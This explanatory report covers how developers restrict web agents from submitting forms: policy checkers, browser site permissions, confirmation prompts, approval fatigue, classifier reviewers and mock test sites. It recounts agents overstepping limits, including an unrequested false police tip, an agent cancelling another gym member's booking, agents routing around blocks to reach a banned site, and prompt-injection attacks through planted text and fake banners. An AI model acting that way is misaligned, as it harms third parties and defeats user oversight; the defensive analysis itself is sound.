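A developer can approve a few forms in advance and have software refuse the rest, so that nobody has to judge every form an agent meets. This software, called a policy checker, sits between the agent and the browser and compares each action the agent requests with a written policy. It refuses any action the policy doesn't permit, which is known as default deny, and it does this from outside the model.

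### From a request to a decision

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, specify such a checker in detail. Progent is a language for writing rules about tool calls, which are an agent's requests to programs such as an email client. The checker handles every request in the same order:

1. The model requests an action, and the checker receives the request before the tool does.
2. The checker picks out the rules about that tool and tests the prohibitions first. If one matches, it refuses the action.
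3. It then tests the permissions. If one matches, the action runs.
4. If nothing matches, it refuses.

A refusal can end the run, hand the decision to the user, or send the agent an error message. The comparison doesn't use a model, so the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer, even if planted text prompted the request.

The order of the rules matters because several people may have written them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software around a model, lists failures such as an old "always allow" overriding a newer ban, or an add-on adding a tool that a rule should have blocked. Checking bans before permissions avoids both problems if all the rules are in one list. Progent also ranks policies by authority, so a policy for one task can't lift an organisation's ban.

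When Progent blocks an action, its default error message gives the reason, then tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. This is good advice for an agent that an attacker has diverted from its real work, but an agent whose practice form won't load may follow it by using a real form. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models that had a sufficient, limited tool available, and found that many quickly moved to broader and more powerful tools after a failure. For forms, a better message would be "You may not use this form. Report what you have found and stop."

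### A sample policy and the police tip

Suppose a student asks an agent how newspapers reported a flood in the 1950s. The agent needs to read widely and to search a library catalogue and a newspaper archive. A developer could write this policy:

| Requested action | Where | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open a page with GET, scroll or click | Any site | Run |
| Type, press keys or send data with POST | The catalogue's search page and the archive's search page | Run |
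| Type, press keys or send data with POST | Any other page on those two sites | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Anywhere | Refuse |

The checker has to inspect both the clicks and keystrokes the model requests and the GET and POST requests leaving the browser. The policy permits clicks everywhere because the agent couldn't follow links without them, but if a click causes the browser to send a POST request, the checker tests that request separately.

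Suppose the agent reaches the Philadelphia police's page about an unsolved murder. It can open the page, which is a GET request, and click in the message box, which sends nothing. It then tries to type "I may have information regarding this case," the words that opened the real tip, according to Bot Mutiny. The checker refuses because the page is not on either of the two named sites, so the developer didn't have to anticipate police tips. If the agent had found a way to fill in the box without typing, clicking the submit button would most likely have produced a POST request to the police, which the checker would also have refused.

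Most of the policy's holes come from allowing clicks and GET requests everywhere. An agent could still cancel a booking through a badly built link, or make edits through long addresses, as agents did on the German wiki. The policy also blocks the POST requests that some pages send while they load, so those pages may not display properly.

Limiting the agent to reading would have been a poor fit for Anthropic's test, because a tester who wanted to see it use forms would have learned very little.

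### What a policy can name

The sample policy names sites, pages, request methods and types of browser action. The table compares these and other options, using the police tip as the test case.

| What the policy names | Example | Does it stop the tip? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Use only these two sites | Yes, unless the police site is one of them | Every form on a permitted site is open |
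| Tools | Allow "search", refuse "send_email" | Only if sending a form is a separate tool | One click tool can do almost anything |
| Tool arguments | Send email only to Alice | Yes, if the request identifies the page or recipient | A click may carry only a position on the screen |
| Request methods | Allow only GET | Yes, if the form uses POST | GET can change things, and some POST requests are harmless |
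| Reading and acting, separately | Read anywhere, act on two sites | Yes, unless the agent may act on the police site | Someone must decide where the agent may act |

Permissions that name an action's arguments work best when the agent uses tools with clear meanings. *AC4A* (2026) grants read and create permissions separately for each item. If the user lets the agent read the June calendar, the system blocks a request for July. An agent that has found a flight can't book it until the user grants permission to create a booking for that flight, and it then also needs permission to read the credit card.

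Clicks are much harder to restrict, and Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain in *ceLLMate* why rules about them are easy to get round. They blocked an agent from going directly to the site Hacker News, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Their system therefore checks the requests that leave the browser. The position of a click doesn't show what it will do, but a POST request to a certain address on GitLab, a code-sharing site, adds a security key to the user's account.

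ceLLMate needs a site map for agents, in which the website's developers match requests to actions such as "ViewCart" or "PlaceOrder". A policy can then permit an action under a condition, such as an order of no more than $50. An agent could get around that limit by placing two orders for $49 each, so the system can also count orders.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate on two harmless GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. To simulate an agent under an attacker's complete control, they wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted attacks, such as deleting a project. ceLLMate blocked all 12, and pages loaded 7% to 15% more slowly. The test is strong evidence that the blocking works, but every attack needed an action that the policy didn't permit. If the policy allows comments, ceLLMate doesn't check what they contain. The agent is also no safer than before where the site map is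 incomplete, and a small police site may never have a map.

Website owners could also publish their own rules. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a site states what agents may do. The agent's browser can enforce a rule about one element, such as a ban on clicking the "Post" button, but a rule about conduct, such as a ban on impersonating an administrator, can only guide the model. The Philadelphia police could have used such a file to close the tip form to agents while keeping it open to anonymous witnesses. This would work only if the agent's developer chose to respect the file.

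### Site permissions in current browsers

Google's design for agents in Chrome separates reading from acting by origin, which is roughly a website's address without the individual page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read content from the read-only set, and may also click and type on the read-writable set. The model doesn't see frames from origins in neither set, such as an advertisement embedded in a page. A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task, and Google keeps web content away from it so that planted text can't influence the decision.

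Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set. In a later description of the browsing agent, Google Cloud still presents the restriction to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" as a core part of the design.

For the flood research, this design could prevent the tip by putting the police site in the read-only set. But an origin covers a whole site. If the user's task involves the police site, the gating function may let the agent act there, which makes both the search box and the tip form available. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then reviews a description of each proposed action and vetoes it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. In Anthropic's test the goal was to perform example tasks on the page, so such a critic might well have approved the tip. Chrome's agent is also supposed to get permission before sending messages, though Parker writes only that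 it "will try to pause".

Another Chrome check would help with GET requests. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome accepts only known, public addresses. Google uses the check to stop made-up addresses from carrying private data to an attacker, but it would probably also have stopped the German wiki edits, since each edit needed a new address containing the agent's text.

The boundaries between sites were weaker in practice than the design suggests. Browsers normally keep one site from reading another's data through a rule called the same-origin policy. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports tests of several browser agents in January and February 2026. In several products, the separation between sites held only as long as the agent resisted planted instructions. The researchers stole data across sites through ChatGPT Atlas and found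 the preconditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. The companies may have fixed these problems since.

Anthropic's browser extension lets users grant permission for a whole site. According to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, if a user chooses "Always allow actions on this site", Claude asks again only before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Company administrators can restrict Claude to an allowlist of sites. The guide also prohibits some actions on every site, including purchases, account creation and permanent deletions.

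Submitting a form is not on either list. The prohibitions closely resemble those in the Philadelphia test, and they would also fail to cover an anonymous tip. Depending on the mode the user has chosen, Claude asks before each action, reviews each action for safety itself, or skips approvals altogether. The safety review is the default in the extension's newer side panel, and it improves on a list alone because it also covers unlisted actions. But the guide's examples of what Claude looks for are data theft and planted instructions, and a false tip involves neither.

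Anthropic also blocks certain categories of site, such as those known for pirated content. *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* says the company has probably missed some sites in these categories and asks users to report them. An administrator's allowlist avoids this problem because any site not on the list stays blocked.

### Policies written for each task

A fixed policy will be too loose for some tasks and too tight for others. An agent that summarises email doesn't need permission to send it, but one that answers email does. Several research systems therefore have a language model write a new policy for each task.

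In Progent, the model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to do the tasks in Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week". At first the agent may only search for that email. The task in it is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post on Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the policy is narrowed to allow posts only to that user. If a planted message then instructs the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the checker blocks the action because no rule permits sending email.

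Untrusted text could trick a model that reads it into widening the policy. To prevent this, Progent applies a policy change automatically only if the new policy allows no tool calls that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, compares the two policies, so a tricked model can't widen the policy unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both. These tests used the most permissive approver possible, one that accepted every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo instead,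 no attack succeeded, and the reviewer had to decide on only 6% of the changes.

The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted most of the attacks, and Progent reduced their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. That is still a large proportional reduction, but Progent has fewer successful attacks left to prevent as models improve. An outside analysis, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), objects that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand and that automatic updates still depend on a model to filter out planted instructions. The solver resolves the second objection only if someone rejects the bad expansions. A more basic problem for web agents, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge, is that Progent doesn't cover agents that click on things in a browser.

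*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system that writes the whole policy before the agent starts. The model that writes the policy receives the user's request and some trusted context, such as folder names and colleagues' email addresses, but never the contents of an email. For a task about answering urgent work email, the policy allowed sending email only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it prohibited deleting anything. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English, so a person can check it.

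They ran an agent on 20 file and email tasks, such as backing up important files. On average, it completed 14.0 with no policy, 12.2 when it could do anything except delete, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy against changing anything. Some of the tasks lost under Conseca failed because it blocked steps that were useful but not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary in it. Unlike the ban on deletion, Conseca also stopped the agent from forwarding security emails to an employee whose message demanded them, except when the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails said. The trial was small, with one planted email and an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

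CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads emails and pages, but it can only supply values for the program to use, such as a date or an address. Text on a page can give the program a wrong value, but it can't add a step. This guarantees the plan's structure, which is stronger protection than a low rate of successful attacks. Because the plan is fixed in advance, the agent struggles with tasks where the next step depends on what it reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a further layer that checks individual tool calls by where their data came from.

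Using a website seems to be that kind of task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets round part of the difficulty by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. A typical plan had about 40 branches, for cases such as a cookie banner, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, the public test of computer use, the system was given five attempts at each task and completed 62 of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had managed without the restriction. The paper's headline figure, that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, comes from this result. On the first attempt, the system completed 31 tasks, or 28%. The method also used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and developers pay for.

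An agent following a fixed plan could still be tricked. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing cookie banners.

These systems mostly defend against attackers, and nobody attacked the agent in Philadelphia. A tight policy should still help with ordinary mistakes, because the checker blocks unnecessary actions whatever their cause, but AgentDojo and ASB don't measure how often it prevents such mistakes. CaMeL would have had trouble with an assignment to invent a task for each page, because its planner doesn't have access to the page. The plan would have had to be as general as "fill in the form, if there is one", which would have allowed the tip.

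*Environment Steering* (2026), a more recent system, comes closer to preventing an agent from submitting a tip form. It also writes rules for each task, and it refuses an outbound action if the task authorises no destination for it. If the system treats submitting a web form as an outbound action, an agent on a research task would not be allowed to write to the police. The agent could still read widely, because the system doesn't limit which pages it may visit unless the task names an address.

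### When the policy is wrong

A checker enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based checker, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Its rules performed well on labelled test cases, but these tests can't show that the rules cover every tool and every task.

When a model writes the policy, it can still leave out a needed restriction. Tsai and Bagdasarian count this as one of two basic limits of their approach, because the policy depends on how well the model understands the user's wishes, social norms and the task. The other limit is that the model sees only trusted context. Given Anthropic's assignment and its five bans, the model could reasonably have written a rule that allowed forms, and the checker would then have let the tip through.

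Models also make mistakes when the instructions are clear. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model turn written access rules into code in a single step, as a baseline for a more careful method. Of the policies that should have denied something, 62.5% were wrong, often because the code contained no working prohibition. The model also dropped conditions, so a rule about "the assigned nurse" could become a rule about any nurse. On the web, the same mistake would widen "the library's search page" to "the library's website", which may have a form for writing to the librarians.

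Choosing from ready-made rules is easier than writing new ones. In the ceLLMate tests, three models picked the right set of rules for at least 94% of tasks in every category. They made ordinary mistakes, such as confusing a wishlist with a shopping cart. But a model can choose only from rules that someone has already written.

Users could write the rules themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the assistant's unrequested actions than people who decided on each action individually. They had mostly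 postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they then approved most of what the assistant proposed.

Five of the 18 actions also fell outside all four categories and ran automatically, because a prohibition list allows anything it doesn't cover. This did no harm here, since all five were part of the assigned task. On the open web, an assistant would eventually find an action that no category covered but the user objected to.

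Strict policies work poorly for open-ended tasks. Someone who asks an agent to "purchase a coffee maker" may want it to compare shops, but ceLLMate rejects the request because it doesn't name a site. Conseca can't predict which actions to allow when the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a manager's email. When a user leaves part of a task open, a policy written in advance must either rely on a guess about that part or block the task.

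### Wrong refusals and wrong permissions

Yan also tested a model that reads a tool's description and assigns the tool to categories such as spending or sending, so that a checker can apply the right rule. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% that it should have left alone. Sending the model's least confident answers to a person reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised the wrongly stopped ones to 7%.

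These rates come from a deliberately difficult set of tools, but they can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose they applied to individual actions, and an agent requested 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. The last row shows the result under the sample policy if one harmful action is a click on a link that changes something through a GET request and 40 harmless ones are searches on other sites.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run, out of 20 | Harmless actions stopped or delayed, out of 980 |
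|---|---|---|
| No checker | 20 | 0 |
| A model sorts the actions and a checker blocks the banned categories | About 3 | About 39 |
| The same, but a person decides uncertain cases | About 2, plus any the person approves | About 69 |
| The sample policy | 1 | 40 |

With the sorting model and no person, the checker would stop about 56 actions, about 39 of them by mistake. It would wrongly stop only 4% of harmless actions, but harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. A user who finds that seven in ten stops are pointless will be tempted to loosen the policy or turn the checker off.

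Wrongly stopping 4% of harmless actions can interrupt much more than 4% of tasks. If a task takes 20 harmless actions and each has an independent 4% chance of being stopped, the chance of finishing without a stop is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%, so more than half of such tasks would be interrupted. The real share may be lower because errors cluster. A checker that blocks one search on a site will probably block the next one too. An agent can also often find another permitted route after a stop.

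Compared with no checker, the sorting model prevents about 17 harmful actions and causes 39 needless stops, so it is worth using if one harmful action is worse than two or three needless stops. Sending the uncertain cases to a person prevents at most 0.6 more harmful actions and adds about 29 interruptions, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful action is worse than about 49 interruptions. A false statement in a murder case is surely that harmful, but an unwanted newsletter probably isn't.

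## Asking a person before a form is sent

Many errands end with a form that the user wants the agent to send, so a developer can't just block every submission. With a confirmation step, the agent does everything up to the submission, then waits for a person to approve or reject it.

### What the person approves

Suppose a user asks an agent to request a check-up through the dentist's website. A careful confirmation step would go like this:

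1. The agent fills in the form and stops before sending it.
2. The developer's program reads the recipient and the contents of every field from the page and shows them to the user.
3. The user approves the submission, corrects it or rejects it.
4. Just before sending, the program reads the page again. If the recipient and contents still match what the user approved, it allows one submission. If they differ, the approval expires and the program asks again.
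5. The program checks that the submission went through and tells the user.

OpenAI similarly advises developers to have the agent finish whatever work is safe before it pauses, then ask for approval by stating what data the agent will send, to whom and why. In an OpenAI booking demo, the agent fills in a made-up reservation and asks for approval, and the program checks the saved fields afterwards.

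The program should copy the form's contents from the page because the model's summary may be misleading. If Anthropic is right that Claude was only producing example content in the Philadelphia case, the model might have asked "Submit the example content?", and a busy tester might have agreed. A prompt that showed "To: Philadelphia police" above a first-person account of seeing a suspect would have been much harder to approve by mistake.

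The approval also has to cover the form's exact contents, not just a click on the "Request" button. Say the user approves an appointment on Tuesday at ten, but another patient takes that slot and the page switches the form to Thursday at four. An agent with permission to click "Request" would ask for an appointment the user can't attend. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, because something changes between the check and the action. Google's sample instructions tell the agent to get the latest screen after the user confirms. The model may then notice the change, but the earlier approval remains in effect.

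If any change to the page cancelled a person's approval, a rotating advertisement would cancel almost every approval. A program can instead compare only the recipient and the fields, but it would then miss other important changes, such as a new line above the button about a $50 fee for missed appointments.

Asking the user once the form is complete can be too late, because some pages save text as the agent types. OpenAI therefore counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, and wants the user's consent first. Its definition of sensitive data includes contact information, so the agent would need consent before typing the user's phone number, unless the user had already approved that use. On a page that might save text automatically, the agent can show the user a draft in the chat before typing anything.

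The step also fails if the agent doesn't know which click sends the form. Google's sample has the model fill in everything and then ask before the last click, such as on "Submit". Anthropic's agents on the government website expected another page after the button they pressed, so this rule would have given them no reason to ask. A policy checker that held every outgoing POST request for approval would have caught a normal submission whatever the agent expected, though it would also have caused some needless pauses.

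When the model writes scripts, a single request can fill in and send several forms. OpenAI's sample code prints each script and runs it only if a person types "yes", which helps little if that person can't read code. OpenAI calls this check a conservative demonstration and tells developers to enforce permissions inside the functions the script calls, so that the script pauses before it submits a form.

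### When current agents must ask

The table compares OpenAI's advice to developers, Anthropic's rules for its Chrome extension and Google's guide for developers.

| Action | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Ask every time | Prohibited | A built-in policy asks or blocks |
| Sending an email or chat message | Ask every time | No specific rule | A built-in policy restricts it |
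| Typing sensitive data | Ask, unless the user approved that use in advance | Ask every time | Sample instructions: ask before revealing identifiers such as bank details |
| Submitting a form | Ask every time if it goes to a third party | No specific rule | No built-in policy, but sample instructions mention "Submit" buttons |

OpenAI comes closest to naming form submission, the action that Anthropic's test instructions left out. Its agents should ask immediately before "sending, posting, submitting, or otherwise representing the user to a third party". This wording covers most contact forms and applications. An anonymous tip is less clear because it arguably doesn't represent the user, but the sensible reading is that "submitting" covers it.

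The rule has broadened since January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an early web agent. The announcement, quoted in Futurism, gave "submitting an order or sending an email" as examples of actions that needed approval.

Claude asks before every action, including ordinary form submissions, only in the Chrome extension's manual mode. Anthropic advises users to stay close, or return to manual approval, for work with real consequences, including "messages sent as you". But it also recommends form-filling as a simple task for beginners, although judging what will happen once someone receives a form may not be simple, even when filling it in is.

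Anthropic's product page, *Claude in Chrome*, is more cautious and promises that purchases, financial actions and "anything you can't undo" will wait for the user. A sent form usually can't be undone. The permissions guide instead prohibits purchases outright and has no general rule about irreversible actions. At launch, the extension asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*.

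Google's safety system has seven built-in categories: financial transactions, changes to sensitive records, communication tools, account creation, changes to data, privacy consent and legal terms. A police tip might count as communication or as a change to government records, or it might fall outside all seven. Developers can switch off some categories.

The sample instructions that Google offers developers go further by requiring approval before the agent sends data to any third party or misrepresents who is writing. Either rule should cover the police tip. But for anything outside the listed categories, the agent defaults to "Actuate", meaning carry on without asking. A list of actions that need approval can therefore miss some actions, just as a list of forbidden actions can. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide avoided this with a general principle that developers should pause the agent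 exactly when its next action "would create external risk".

Even a complete rule works only if the developer's code asks the user. Google's sample function for handling these requests prints the reason for the pause and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is a placeholder, and Google tells developers to prompt the user, but an application that kept it unchanged would approve every request without asking.

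### How often models ask when they should

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes scores for how well models handle confirmations while using a computer. The table shows three of the seven models.

| Type of action | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes communication | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| General confirmations | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

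OpenAI doesn't define the score or give the number of test cases. If the score is the share of cases in which the model asked when it should have, GPT-5.6 Sol skipped about one in 14 of the general confirmations. All seven models score between 0.91 and 0.94 on general confirmations. OpenAI also doesn't give a separate score for forms. The police tip could count as high-stakes communication, where Sol almost always asks, or as a general confirmation.

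In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz worries that good scores on expected actions may not carry over to "things we did not know to look for". The concern is reasonable, since people who write such a test have to think of each action first, just as they would when writing a list of prohibitions.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. According to the developer site Tenten, OpenAI's internal test of computer use found unintended behaviour in 22.0% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but the test measured what the models did rather than whether they asked first. In an update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

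OpenAI also treats asking too often as a fault. It tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" alongside deceptive behaviours. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to ask when the answer could materially change the result. OpenAI warns that the model may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

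A simple rule is to ask the user before sending a form when *p* × *H* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that sending it will do harm, *H* is the size of that harm and *c* is the burden of interrupting the user. OpenAI's 2025 *Operator System Card* describes a related approach, ranking actions by the potential harm "to the user or others" and by how easily someone could reverse that harm.

The table applies the rule using invented numbers, with harm measured in minutes of people's time and each interruption counted as half a minute.

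| Submission | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site search | 1 in 10,000 | 10 minutes | 0.001 minutes | No |
| A contact message in the agent's own words | 1 in 20 | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes |
| A police tip that nobody requested | 1 in 2 | 2,400 minutes | 1,200 minutes | Yes |

The 2,400 minutes are a detective's 40-hour week and don't include the distress to a victim's family. Even without counting that distress, asking about the tip would be worthwhile if the chance of harm were only about one in 4,800. The contact message is a closer case. If the user had dictated it word for word and named the recipient, the probability of harm might fall to one in 200 and the expected harm to 0.3 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to ask.

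OpenAI's rule would still require the user to confirm the dictated message. That takes half a minute, but a fixed rule doesn't rely on the agent's own estimates. In Philadelphia, an agent that thought it was writing example content would have put the probability of harm near zero and sent the tip. A developer can avoid this by setting minimum values in advance, for instance by treating any free-text message to an organisation as risky unless the user asked for it.

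Combining requests also interrupts the person less often. OpenAI allows an agent to group several risky actions into one confirmation if they are imminent and well defined. The agent could show the woman comparing removal firms one message and its four recipients together. It couldn't ask her to approve "any further enquiries", because neither of them would yet know what those were.

### Approval fatigue

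The rule assumes that a person who sees a harmful form will reject it. If the person rejects it with probability *q*, asking is worthwhile only when *p* × *H* × *q* > *c*. The best figures for *q* come from coding agents, and they are low.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

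Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

At a *q* of 13.6%, the expected benefit of asking about the contact message falls from 3 minutes to about 0.4, which is less than the user loses to the interruption. The police tip is still well worth asking about. Each prompt may also leave the user less attentive to the next one, so a developer who adds confirmations for site searches could make the user more likely to approve a police tip without checking it.

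These numbers may be too pessimistic for forms. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and a dangerous command is harder to read than a message in plain English. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may reject many plans because they want a different approach rather than because they see a danger, but they do seem to read them. A confirmation that shows a recipient and a short message is arguably closer to a plan than to a command.

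People in Yan's study blocked more unrequested actions when they decided on each one, which also suggests that individual approval can work. But someone who supervises an agent all day will see many more actions than Yan's participants did, and users often respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

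### Letting a classifier approve

In Anthropic's automatic mode, another AI model reviews most actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps.

In the version Anthropic described first, safe actions such as reading a file run without review. The classifier checks riskier actions in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision, biased towards blocking. The model reasons at length only about actions flagged in the first stage. The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This stops the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps most planted text out of the classifier's input.

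When an action is blocked, Claude normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested both stages together on its own data. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

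In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A web agent could make a similar mistake by cancelling an appointment when a user asked it to "sort out my appointments".

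In the experiment with testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of those 937 and blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. Anthropic later had Apollo Research, the safety group, attack the classifier with synthetic examples, and improvements reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier misses accidental mistakes.

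OpenAI's automatic reviewer also seems to help. Tenten reports that with the reviewer on, unintended behaviour in OpenAI's computer-use test fell to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

It is hard to say whether such a classifier would have stopped the police tip. One of Claude Code's default rules blocks sending data to a service the user never specified, which describes the tip well. But Anthropic had told the agent to perform example tasks on random pages, and a classifier could have taken that as consent for the agent to use any form it found. The Claude Code classifier also wouldn't have had access to the text of the murder page. The automated check in Chrome has access to the latest screenshot, so it would have had a better chance. Anthropic's published test results are for Claude Code, and none measure mistaken form submissions.

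### Predicting the user's answer

A system could also learn what each user tends to approve, and ask only when it is unsure. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share in various situations. They then built a model to predict these decisions by combining a language model, which received examples of the user's earlier choices, with collaborative filtering, which uses the choices of similar people.

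The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly overall, and 94.4% when only predictions above a stricter confidence threshold were counted. It is unclear from the paper whether those confident predictions covered 74.1% of the decisions or left out that share. The user would have to answer about a quarter of the questions in the first case and about three quarters in the second.

Without a record of the user's choices, accuracy was 66.9%. A history of one to four requests improved it by 10.8%, so the predictions would become more useful after a new user had answered only a few prompts. But about one in 18 of even the confident predictions was wrong, which may be acceptable for sharing a favourite film but not a diagnosis.

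Wu and colleagues studied access to data but not actions in the world. Their method might predict that a user will share a phone number with a dentist, because people make similar choices repeatedly. It would have little relevant data when an agent tried to contact the police for the first time, and a user's privacy preferences can't be used to check whether a witness statement is true. Prediction therefore seems most useful for routine forms, where it could save the user's attention for unusual ones.

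### When nobody is there to answer

A confirmation step needs someone to respond. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes recurring tasks that users can schedule, and a user may well be asleep when one of them reaches a form. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the agent can in some cases proceed automatically if it asks for feedback and the user doesn't provide it. This is sensible for a question about formatting, but if the same rule applied to forms, the agent would send them after a short delay without anyone's approval.

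The safer rule is to treat silence as a refusal. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, for instance, it can't ask anyone what to do after repeated blocks, so it ends the run. A less drastic option is to save the unsent form, finish the rest of the task and show the user these drafts in the morning. By then a page may have changed or the site may have logged the user out, so the program would have to reload the form and check that it still matched the draft before sending it.

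The same problem is bigger in large tests. If a company runs a test 5,000 times and each run needs one half-minute approval, somebody has to spend about 42 hours approving forms. Few people would read the last thousand carefully. For such tests, it makes more sense to ban submissions on live sites and let the agents submit forms only on mock ones.

### The stranger's consent

Even an attentive user can consent only on their own behalf. Scott's *Claude agent hacked a gym's booking API* describes how Andrew Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class, asked OpenClaw, an agent running a Claude model, whether it could move him up. The gym's system let the agent cancel other people's reservations, and it cancelled the one held by the person at the top of the list. Bird asked it to undo this, but it couldn't.

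A confirmation step might have prevented the cancellation. Many people would refuse a prompt that read "Cancel another member's place?", but "Move you up the list?" would have sounded harmless. The prompt for any form should therefore name the recipient and anyone else the form could affect. Google's Gemini 2.5 model card lists filling in the wrong form as a possible failure, but describes the danger as an irreversible action "that could harm a user". A prompt written only to prevent harm to the user could easily leave out the other gym member.

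Even if Bird had approved the cancellation, the other member would still have lost the place. The decision rule should therefore count harm to strangers, although the user may give it little weight. Anthropic tells users of the Chrome extension that they remain responsible for any messages Claude sends. That gives them a reason to read a form before approving it, but it doesn't give the recipient a say in whether it is sent.

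Some submissions should therefore stay blocked even if the user approves them, such as cancelling a stranger's booking or giving the police a statement the user knows is false. Software can block the cancellation if the booking system shows whose reservation it is, and the gym's own system should have refused the request. A false statement is harder to stop because the user may be the only one who knows it is false.

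## Test sites, monitoring and finding out afterwards

A form submission that gets past the instructions, the policy and the person approving it still does no harm if nobody receives it. Testers can arrange this because they control what the agent is connected to. A user whose agent is doing a real task has to rely instead on monitoring, good records and the receiving website's own defences.

### Building a test that reaches nobody

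The most thorough method is a mock site, a copy of the form with its own small server. The server saves the agent's submissions in a database that only the testers read. Building the copy and keeping it running makes sense for a visa form that a company will test thousands of times, but not for a test on random webpages.

Testers can also use recorded pages, which take less work to set up than a working test site. A program visits the real site once, saves the server's responses and later plays them back to the agent. The agent can read any page the program visited. If it submits a form, however, the recording has no response to the text it entered, so the agent gets an error or a standard thank-you page.

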